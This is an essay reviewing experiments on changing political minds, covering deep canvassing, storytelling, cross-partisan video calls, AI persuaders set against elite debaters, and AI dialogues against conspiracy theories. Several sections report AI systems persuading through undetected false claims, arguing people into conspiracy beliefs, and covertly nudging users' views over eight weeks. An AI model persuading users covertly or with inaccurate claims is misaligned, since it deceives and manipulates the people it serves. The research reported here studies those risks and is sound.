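In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had most of their 527 American participants discuss a political issue with a chatbot. Participants argued either for their own view or against it, and the chatbot took the opposite side. Those who argued for their own view moved further toward the opposing view than those who argued against it (*d* = 0.20). The gap between their feelings toward people who agreed with them and people who didn't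 also shrank more (*d* = 0.21).

People who defended their own view may have shifted because of the chatbot's arguments rather than their own, although the result looks like the opposite of self-persuasion. They heard a capable opponent argue against their view, while people who attacked their own view heard the chatbot defend it.

Arguing against one's own view worked better when the chatbot was collaborative than when it treated the exchange as a contest. People who argued against their own view also scored slightly higher on a measure of perspective-taking two weeks later (*d* = 0.17). However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the comparison group who wrote essays without a chatbot had only ten people by then. This result is weak evidence for a popular classroom exercise, though the exercise may still help a debater predict what her opponent will say.

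### When to stop

Someone who leaves a debate too early may have mistaken an annoying critic for a dishonest one. Lewandowsky, Mann and colleagues, in *Science and the Public*, propose guidelines to help researchers tell legitimate criticism from bad-faith harassment. They also want sceptical members of the public to be able to criticise research without others misjudging their motives. An opponent's persistence alone is a poor reason to stop debating, since an honest critic who hasn't had an answer will also persist.

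The signs below are practical suggestions that nobody has tested as a set. Unless there are threats, it seems fair to try once more before leaving.

| Sign | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The opponent repeats a claim without mentioning the answer to it. | Ask what he thinks is wrong with the answer. |
| He abandons each claim as soon as someone questions it. | Ask him to choose one and stay with it. |
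| Both sides are becoming ruder. | Make one calm reply and concede something true. |
| The speaker has made the same point three times. | Ask whether anyone watching has a question. |
| The speaker can't think of anything that would change her own mind. | Look again at the estimate she wrote down before preparing. |
| The opponent threatens someone or publishes private information. | Nothing. Leave, keep a record and report it. |

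The third suggestion has some support, because Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found that people tend to copy the tone of what they are answering. If the opponent stays abusive after a respectful reply, the speaker has at least learned that her tone wasn't the only problem.

An advocate who stops after a clear answer probably loses little influence with the audience. In Schmid and Werner's experiments, the advocate made only two comments, and these were enough to reduce the damage. The researchers did not test whether more comments would help further. Continuing may also make the advocate less willing to join the next argument. Scientists who received more personal attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic reported that the experience had affected their readiness to speak in public.

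If people are still watching, she should say why she is leaving, so that her silence doesn't look like defeat. She might say, "I've given the police figures and explained where they come from. If you think any are wrong, tell me which ones and I'll look at them. Otherwise I'll leave it there." If he names a figure, she should look at it.

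## Private conversations built on stories and listening

In a private conversation, people can talk about what has happened to them as well as what they think. Canvassers who do this with voters have produced small changes in attitude that lasted for months. Most of the effect seems to come from the stories they tell. In the best test of listening, people thought better of a speaker who listened to them but were no easier to persuade.

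### What happens at the door

Deep canvassing is a longer doorstep conversation that exchanges personal stories without judging the voter. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, describe a version about unauthorised immigrants, which went roughly like this:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks what the voter thinks of a policy, and asks what she sees as the considerations on each side.
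2. He shows interest in her answers and expresses no disapproval, even if she says something hostile about immigrants.
3. He talks about an immigrant he knows, or about himself if he is one, and asks about her own experience with immigrants.
4. He asks about a time when someone showed her compassion when she really needed it.
5. He asks questions that let her work out for herself what these stories imply.
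6. He addresses common misconceptions and explains why he supports the policy.
7. He asks whether the conversation changed her view, and why.

The canvassers spent about six weeks trying out questions. They considered asking voters about a time when they had shown compassion to someone, but felt this produced less understanding of what immigrants go through.

The method is based on the idea that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image, because changing their minds means admitting a mistake. Stories may also be harder to argue with than claims. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but she has no obvious reply to an immigrant describing his first winter in the country.

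Canvassers also hope that voters will persuade themselves by saying the conclusion aloud. Dave Fleischer, who founded a canvassing programme in Los Angeles, told The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, that voters remembered only two things: "They remembered we were nice, and they remembered what they told us." Later experiments give some reason to doubt that the canvassers' niceness and the voters' own words are what change people's views.

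### The retracted study and the Miami experiment

Deep canvassing became famous through a study that the journal Science later retracted. In December 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser increased support for gay equality for at least nine months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who wanted to do similar research, examined the data LaCour had posted. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, showed that the answers voters supposedly gave before the conversations were statistically indistinguishable from those in a national survey. The later changes in those answers looked like perfectly regular random noise.

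Nine days later, in *Editorial retraction* (McNutt, 2015), Science withdrew the article with Green's agreement but without LaCour's. The journal cited false claims about sponsors and payments to participants, and the lack of original data to check, in a statement reproduced in iMediaEthics' *Science Retracts Same-Sex Marriage Study*. Broockman credits LaCour's public dataset, saying "The hero here is open data" in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025).

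The retraction left open whether the method worked. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. The experiment involved 56 canvassers and 501 voters who came to the door. The researchers had randomly assigned some voters to a conversation about transgender people, lasting about ten minutes, and the others to one about recycling. Canvassers asked voters in the first group to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different.

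Voters in that group became about 10 points warmer toward transgender people on a 0–100 scale, and the difference between the groups persisted for at least three months. Support for the law didn't differ between the groups after three days or three weeks, and the researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender". When the six-week survey defined it, support was 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale among voters who had discussed transgender people.

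The researchers then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained.

### Conversations with and without stories

Kalla and Broockman's three later experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, including the comparison groups. The first took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections. Some voters had the full conversation about immigration, some had the same conversation without the stories, and others briefly discussed an unrelated subject.

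The other two experiments were about transgender people. In the second, canvassers showed voters a video in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet. Some canvassers also exchanged stories with the voters, while others only discussed the video. The third experiment used telephone calls.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations (*d*), averaged over follow-up surveys. The surveys began within about a week and continued for a month, or for several months in the case of immigration.

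| Conversation | Average length | Support for inclusive policies | Reduction in prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, with stories | 11 minutes | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Immigration, without stories | 5 minutes | Not distinguishable from zero | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Transgender people, video and personal stories | 10.5 minutes | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, video only | 7.7 minutes | 0.07 | 0.09 |
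| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.03 | 0.05 |

These effects are small. With a *d* of 0.08, a randomly chosen voter from the canvassed group would have a more favourable attitude than one from the comparison group about 52 times in 100. The doorstep conversations about transgender people were about half as effective as the Miami ones, perhaps because the organisations running them had no experience with the method.

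On immigration, the full conversation raised the average share of policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by 2.2 percentage points, though chance could explain that increase. If that estimate is accurate, canvassers gained one extra supporter of a typical policy for about every 45 people they reached. At 11 minutes per person, that took more than eight hours of conversation, not counting time spent at doors where nobody answered.

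The result for conversations without stories may not contradict the evidence that arguments usually move people a little. The full conversation beat the shorter one by only 0.06 on policy views, so the arguments alone may have had an effect of around 0.03, too small for the experiment to detect. The researchers also waited several days before asking any questions, while many survey experiments ask straight away.

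Leaving out the stories made the conversation shorter, which might explain part of the difference. But Kalla and Broockman point out that the longer conversation in the video experiment was no more effective than the shorter one. That experiment also suggests that voters don't need to tell a story of their own, although the estimates don't rule out a difference large enough to matter.

### Who opened the door, and who moved

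For the immigration experiment, the researchers mailed 217,600 registered voters an invitation to take a survey. Only 7,870 completed it, and canvassers later reached 2,374 of them. Those who answered the final survey were slightly older, whiter and more politically active than the voters originally invited. Adjusting for such differences usually made the estimated effects a little larger, but it can't show how people who ignore surveys and strangers at the door would have responded to the conversations.

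About 70% of the people reached for the full conversation finished it. The effects in the table include people who ended it early, so the effect on those who took part was probably larger.

Republicans' views shifted too, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. The Miami conversations also worked with registered voters of both parties. This is encouraging, though many of these voters may not have been committed partisans. The conversations were also about attitudes toward a group of people, and a loyal Republican could become slightly warmer toward immigrants without feeling any less loyal to the party.

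The canvassers in all of these conversations argued for the liberal side, so the results don't show how well conservative canvassers would do. The method also doesn't work on every subject. Kalla and Broockman mention an earlier experiment in which doorstep conversations about abortion failed to persuade people.

A canvasser doesn't seem to need the same background as the voter or the person in the story. The immigration conversations worked whether or not the canvasser was an immigrant. Across eight experiments, *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) found that sharing demographic characteristics with the listener did not reliably help.

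### Testing the story and the listening separately

In the 2018 immigration experiment, canvassers who left out the stories also had less to listen to, so Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) varied storytelling and listening separately in *Listen for a change?*. Trained professional canvassers spoke by video for about ten minutes with each of 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The specific topic was in-state tuition, the lower fees that public universities charge state residents, according to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*.

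The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would listen well, which meant paying close attention to the participant's opinions without judging them. Participants therefore got the story alone, good listening alone, both, or neither.

The story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes toward policy, and these changes lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made participants think better of the canvasser and think more about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive without good listening. This counts against part of the explanation Kalla and Broockman, who both worked on the new experiment, gave in 2020.

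An experiment with an AI system also points to the importance of stories. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk with the system about either immigration or smartphones. People who talked about immigration became slightly less prejudiced (*d* = 0.12) and slightly more favourable to pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14) than those who talked about smartphones. After five weeks, their prejudice was still about 2.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100.

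In the transcripts, the exchanges that best predicted a change were those in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant said she had none, and the AI told her about a particular immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict change. The researchers did not assign these exchanges at random, so participants who were already more open may have been more willing to go along with them.

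### Is it still worth listening first?

The advice to listen first remains popular. In the subtitle of *Hear This*, Monbiot (2026) says that "Radical Listening" could transform politics and block the rise of the far right. The 2025 experiment doesn't support the usual reason for this advice, which is that people become easier to persuade once they feel heard. Someone who listens sympathetically for an hour without saying what she thinks has probably improved her opponent's opinion of her, but may not have changed any of his other views.

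*Listening to Understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and Leary) reports more favourable results from four experiments, in which good listening during a disagreement made the speaker's views less extreme. Talking to an attentive listener may help people notice doubts about their own view without leading them to accept the listener's, so both sets of results can be right. For someone who wants to persuade, the video experiment is the better guide because it measured whether people moved toward a particular position and checked again five weeks later.

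There are other reasons to listen. Ray's neighbour can't choose a relevant story until he knows why Ray wants longer sentences. Ray can also go indoors if he feels ignored, whereas participants in the experiment had agreed to a video call. And the result doesn't justify rudeness, because insulting someone is much worse than failing to listen especially well.

The result suggests that a busy person doesn't need a counsellor's training before she talks to her brother about immigration. If they have only ten minutes, she should spend some of that time telling him something.

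### Earning respect without agreement

Stories can also make people respect an opponent. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked 251 people what would make them respect an opposing moral opinion. Of these, 56% said facts and 21% said personal experience. But in most of the later studies, people respected an opponent who described a personal experience more than one who cited facts.

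In one of these studies, a member of the research team posed as a passer-by in public places in North Carolina and discussed guns with 153 people. The team member always took the opposite side and supported it with either facts or a personal experience. Raters who didn't know which version each participant had heard then judged the recorded replies. They found that participants treated the opponent as more rational, and with more respect, after hearing about a personal experience.

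The type of experience mattered:

- A relevant experience earned more respect than facts, but an irrelevant one did not. An opponent whose business had gone bankrupt gained nothing by mentioning it in a disagreement about guns.
- Using a gun to protect one's family from an intruder earned more respect than taking a firearm safety course.
- People gave the most respect to an opponent who had suffered personally, less when it was a friend or relative, and least when the opponent had only read about it.

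Facts still earned more respect than giving no reason. In disagreements unrelated to morality, such as which blender to buy, facts did as well as experiences.

The size of the advantage is less clear. Kubin and colleagues report a pooled effect on respect of *g* = 1.86, which would be very large. But the effect was 0.38 in their first experiment on the question and 0.54 in one that used newspaper opinion pieces. In a representative sample of 1,565 people, the difference works out to about 0.3. These smaller figures are more believable. In 137 television interviews between political opponents, sharing experiences had no detectable overall effect on respect.

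Kubin and colleagues chose not to study persuasion, because people can respect someone without agreeing with her. A supporter of gun control may respect a woman who used a gun to protect her children and still want stricter laws. Her experience is little evidence of whether guns in the home save more people than they kill. The researchers suggest sharing experiences early in a conversation and introducing facts later, when it turns to policy details. That order is sensible, but it is their speculation.

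### A perfect day with the other party

Some conversations across party lines aim only to make people dislike each other less. Their success depends heavily on the topic, according to two experiments in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022). Santoro and Broockman paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of just over ten minutes.

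In the first experiment, 478 people described their perfect day to each other. Some knew that their partner supported the other party, and the comparison group did not. Knowing this raised people's warmth toward the other party's voters by about 9 points on a 0–100 scale (*d* = 0.34). A pleasant conversation presumably does little to improve someone's view of a party if they don't know that their partner supports it.

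The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics:

| Topic, with the partner's party known | Effect on warmth toward the other party's voters |
|---|---|
| A perfect day | *d* = 0.41 |
| What I like about my own party | No detectable effect |
| What I dislike about the other party | No detectable effect (*d* = 0.15) |

People who explained what they liked about their own party felt much less listened to than the comparison group (*d* = −0.67). But conversations about what people disliked about the other party lasted longest, about 18 minutes, and made people more likely to say that talking across party lines is important. In many of the recordings the researchers heard, people agreed with criticisms of their own party. A committed partisan may find it easier to admit that her party has faults than to listen to a stranger praise the other one.

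When the researchers questioned people from the first experiment again three months later, the warmth had vanished, as it did in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment. Even straight after the calls, people were no more willing to adopt the other party's policies or to put democratic norms ahead of party loyalty when voting.

The participants had all volunteered for a video call with a stranger, so they were probably more sociable than the average partisan. They also didn't expect to meet again. Neighbours who talk about gardening every week might stay on better terms than strangers who talked about it once, but Santoro and Broockman caution that their results may not apply to friends, relatives or co-workers.

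### A conversation that begins with "Lock them up"

Ray's neighbour could try some of this in a private conversation about burglary. He could begin by asking what should happen to people who break into houses.

"Lock them up," says Ray. The neighbour asks how strongly he feels about that, from 0 to 10, and Ray says 10.

"What makes it a 10 for you?"

Ray says that burglars got into his mother's house two years ago and that she still wedges a chair under her bedroom door. The neighbour says he is sorry and asks how she is now, without mentioning the police figures.

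Then he tells Ray about his cousin, who broke into a garage at 19 and spent eight months in prison. "He lost his apprenticeship, and when he came out, the only people who wanted to see him were the ones he'd met inside. A roofer saved him by giving him a job anyway." He asks whether anyone has ever given Ray a second chance. Ray thinks about it and says that he once wrote off a van, and his boss kept him on. "I'd have lost the flat otherwise."

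The neighbour asks Ray whether that changes how he sees someone like the cousin. "Not the ones who did Mum's house," says Ray. "A kid and a garage, maybe." When the neighbour asks for his number, Ray says eight and tells the neighbour not to push it.

The neighbour shouldn't give the eight too much weight, because Ray may be returning a kindness. Kalla and Broockman reduced this problem by later sending voters surveys that seemed unrelated to the canvassers. Ray also still wants to lock up the people who robbed his mother, and nothing in the conversation gives him a reason not to.

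The cousin has to be real, and his story can't show whether short sentences reduce burglary. If Ray asks whether most young burglars turn out like the cousin, the neighbour should say he doesn't know or bring him evidence. A true story about a burglar who was released early and attacked someone could push Ray the other way. Kalla and Broockman suspect that if both sides of a campaign used this method, the effects on policy views might cancel out, though people might become more tolerant of each other.

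A conservative could talk in the same way to a friend who says "Abolish the police". He might describe the night two officers found his father, who has dementia, walking along a main road in his slippers. When he asks about her experience, she may tell him about an officer who keeps stopping her brother, and he should be prepared for her story to change his mind a little too.

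## Argument-heavy text conversations with debaters and AI systems

A persuader in a text chat can answer the other person's objections, which an article or a video can't do. Researchers have recently tested longer arguments in this format, with debaters, canvassers and AI systems as the persuaders. The humans moved strangers' views on policy by about 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 13 or 14. Most of the change had disappeared some months later.

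The AI experiments are relevant to arguments between people because they test what happens when someone who disagrees gets a patient, well-informed answer to every objection. Researchers can also change one feature of an AI system's replies, such as their length, and compare the results across thousands of conversations.

### Debaters, canvassers and AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a person or an AI system that tried to make them agree more, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group chatted with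 an AI system about a non-political subject.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The table shows how much more agreement rose than it did in the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points out of 100) |
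|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Received the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and 7 of practice | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 (14 in the first two experiments alone) |

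Ordinary participants with no preparation were more than half as persuasive as the elite debaters. Individuals within each group differed little, typically by less than a point. This is mildly encouraging for people who think they are bad at arguing.

During coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI system that had beaten them. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written instead. They improved on their earlier results by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

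These effects look much larger than those of deep canvassing, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured them right after the conversation, while the canvassing researchers waited days. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers. The debaters had chosen the ten positions because they expected to argue them persuasively, so someone who can't choose the subject will probably have a smaller effect.

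In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. This result doesn't contradict the evidence for stories in the previous section, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have chosen whatever suited them. A story may also lose much of its effect when typed in 50 words.

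The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, and an AI system increased it by 21p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

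### Opponents who ended up in support

Among participants who opposed the position before the conversation, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The quarter to a third of opponents who crossed over after talking with a person may include some who weren't persuaded, as with the visitors to the climate website. To estimate how many were persuaded, one has to subtract the share of opponents in the control group who also crossed over. If that share were 10%, for example, the human persuaders would have converted 14–24% of opponents and the AI systems 38%. The researchers' estimate of the gap between AI systems and humans, 16.5 percentage points, doesn't depend on this share, because the same amount is subtracted from both.

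These opponents weren't necessarily committed partisans either. Hackenburg and colleagues did not select people for strong loyalties, and someone can oppose a policy mildly and after little thought. The AI systems' advantage over humans held up across almost all the political and demographic groups they examined. It was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the position (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, compared with 3.7 at the 75th), though people who already agreed had less room to move.

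### Long replies full of claims

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over it. The AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. At the debaters' speed, a reply of that length would take

294 / 54 × 95 ≈ 517 seconds,

or nearly nine minutes. Six such replies would take over 50 minutes.

To find out whether this explained the AI systems' success, the researchers made some of them write messages as short and slow as the debaters'. These restricted systems and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, give or take about 1.7 points. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only 6 or 7.

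Hackenburg and colleagues think the important difference is the number of checkable claims. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 averages, each for one kind of human persuader or AI system, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. It also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did.

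That pattern is strong, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, implying a rise from roughly 3 to fewer than 5. Yet the restricted AI systems made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and did no better. Either the extra claims did not help, or the debaters had some other advantage that made up for making fewer.

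*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements, but instructing them to use a lot of information helped with some systems and not others. Using many facts seems to be a good way to persuade people by text, but not a reliable one.

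The number of accurate claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the total number of claims, accurate or not. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader made false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt that the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

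False claims may not work as well in an argument between people who know each other. Participants had a few minutes, were talking to a stranger and had little reason to look anything up. Ray can check his neighbour's burglary figures at the weekend, and if they are wrong, he will remember that they came from his neighbour.

### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers again questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The table compares the immediate and later effects of the same conversations.

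| Persuader | Straight afterwards | 5–10 months later | Plausible range for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI system | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |

The AI systems' effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, though up to about a quarter of it could plausibly have remained.

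Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness or careless answering. This is a fair point about the AI systems, but it is weaker for the human persuaders, whose effects might have been partly due to politeness. Participants may also have forgotten what they read, or heard the other side's case again since.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

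Interest in these conversations grew out of research on beliefs that seemed almost impossible to change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI system GPT-4 Turbo received each description and tried to talk the participant out of the belief in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same system.

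The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. One person may believe that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks because of how a building fell, and another because of a remark by an official. A leaflet about the building would not address the second person's reason. A human sceptic may also know far less about the subject than the believer, who has perhaps spent years collecting what looks like evidence.

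In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 0-to-100 scale, and in the second by 12.3 points more. After the first, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory no longer leaned toward believing it, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Interpreting how many opponents ended in support in the UK experiments requires the same kind of comparison. When the researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, the reduction showed no sign of fading.

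These figures come from the original article. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The corrected abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

The results for the most attached believers come closest to evidence about committed partisans. Among people who gave their theory the highest importance rating, belief fell by about 6 points, less than half the average drop, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 11. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, which many Trump supporters had a political reason to believe, fell by about 11 points.

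Later experiments have mostly supported the finding, but with smaller effects. The original effects were *d* = 1.15 and 0.79. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite a review of nine trials with an average effect of 0.45, which is still large for a conversation of a few minutes. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the method also works on theories deeply rooted in prejudice.

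The persuasive effect seems to come mostly from the evidence itself. *Just the Facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The published version (2026) concludes that only one change substantially weakened the effect, which was telling the AI system to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

A person could presumably use the same evidence as an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are AI. So believers don't seem to be persuaded by a computer's authority.

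In an older experiment without AI, *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016), 813 Hungarians encountered rational arguments against conspiracy theories, ridicule of the people who believe them, or an appeal to empathy with the people the theories accuse. The rational arguments and the ridicule reduced belief, but the appeal to empathy did not. Ridicule is still risky with a friend, because personal attacks made people more extreme in Velez and Liu's experiments.

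In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that results like these are good news about human rationality, because people are responding to reasons. In the original conspiracy experiments, the reasons were sound. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI system's claims as true and none as false. But people respond to bad reasons too, so the accuracy of what they come to believe depends on the evidence they get. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued either for it or against it. Arguing for the theory was effective, and the researchers had to correct the false claims in a second conversation.

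Conspiracy theories are also easier to argue against than most slogans because they make factual claims, such as that explosives brought down a building. Most slogans express values, and dozens of facts about tax revenue may not resolve a disagreement about values.

### Voters who already have a candidate

AI systems have also argued with people about whom to vote for, which most committed partisans have already decided. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over 2 points toward him, according to the website Brewminate. PsyPost's *AI can change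 political opinions by flooding voters* reports that the opinions of people with strong partisan identities shifted too.

Brewminate also reports shifts of about 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and of 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment about legalising psychedelic drugs. Americans had heard about Trump almost daily for nearly a decade, and a six-minute conversation adds little to that, but probably few of them had heard much about psychedelics policy.

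Shifts this small rarely change a vote, but they show that a case for the other candidate can move loyal voters on both sides at least slightly.

### Does it help to tailor the argument?

The AI systems in the conspiracy experiments tailored their arguments by answering the reasons each believer gave. Political campaigns more often tailor a message to someone's age, sex, job or party, on the assumption that a young mother and a retired soldier, for example, need different arguments for the same policy.

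The evidence on persuasion by AI systems is mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* studied 900 people in short online debates against either a person or an AI system. Some of these opponents had personal information about the participants. In debates where the AI system had this information and the two sides were not equally persuasive, the AI system was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure doesn't separate the effect of the personal information from the AI system's general advantage over people.

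*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research that tested the two leading theories about why such conversations work. One is that customised messages fit the listener better, and the other is that discussing an argument makes people think harder about it. AI systems persuaded people to moderate their views, but neither heavily customised messages nor long conversations worked better than a single basic argument.

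This result is a reason not to overestimate the value of conversation, since a good argument may have most of its effect the first time someone reads it. But it is weaker evidence against answering a person's own reasons, at least when those reasons vary as much as they do among conspiracy believers. Everyone in the original conspiracy experiments who discussed a theory got a tailored reply, so the experiments can't show how much the tailoring added. An arguer still loses little by asking for the other person's reasons first.

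### Eight weeks of hints

Someone who wants to change her brother's mind about welfare but expects a quarrel may prefer to drop hints, mentioning a sympathetic example whenever the subject comes near without saying what she wants. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested an AI version of this approach on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

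Participants spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot by using it for everyday tasks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
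|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 17 to 25 |

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. Four in ten people who used it never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even among people who received at least one covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.07 standard deviations. People whose ordinary conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded.

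The open conversation had advantages besides openness. It stayed on one subject, with a median of 212 words on basic income compared with 54 in a covert conversation, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. But even among people who had had an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was less than a third as large as the open one.

Velez and colleagues ran another test that helps to separate the effect of focusing on a subject from the effect of being open about the chatbot's purpose. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a chatbot that hides its purpose can persuade people if they spend a whole conversation on the subject, but not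 if it only mentions the subject in passing.

People exposed to the covert approach were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend. A brother whose sister tried this would probably notice sooner, since he knows her politics, and he would have more reason to feel manipulated.

Basic income was an easy subject, chosen partly because few Americans have firm views on it. The open conversation may have had less effect on people with stronger opinions, although this result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. A similar conversation is unlikely to shift a committed partisan's view of abortion by 21 percentage points.

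### What a person can copy

The easiest thing to imitate is the amount of information in each sentence. Suppose Ray's neighbour is messaging him about burglary. He could write, "Do think about it again, Ray. Crime really isn't as bad as people make out, and it's easy to get carried away by what's in the papers." Or he could write, "The police recorded 900 burglaries here five years ago and 810 last year. Most of the fall was in the town centre. Repeat break-ins fell too." The messages are about the same length, but only the second gives Ray something to check.

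The facts also have to bear on Ray's reasons. If he wants longer sentences because he thinks burglars reoffend as soon as they get out, the neighbour should look for figures on reoffending and be ready to find that they support Ray.

Writing speed matters less outside the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues did not let human persuaders paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. In an email, a person can take half an hour to write 300 well-sourced words, though a friend may stop reading these emails if they arrive every evening.

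A person shouldn't copy the disregard for accuracy that seemed to help persuade people in the experiments. A long list of doubtful claims would be another Gish gallop. If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, the speaker has more responsibility to check them.

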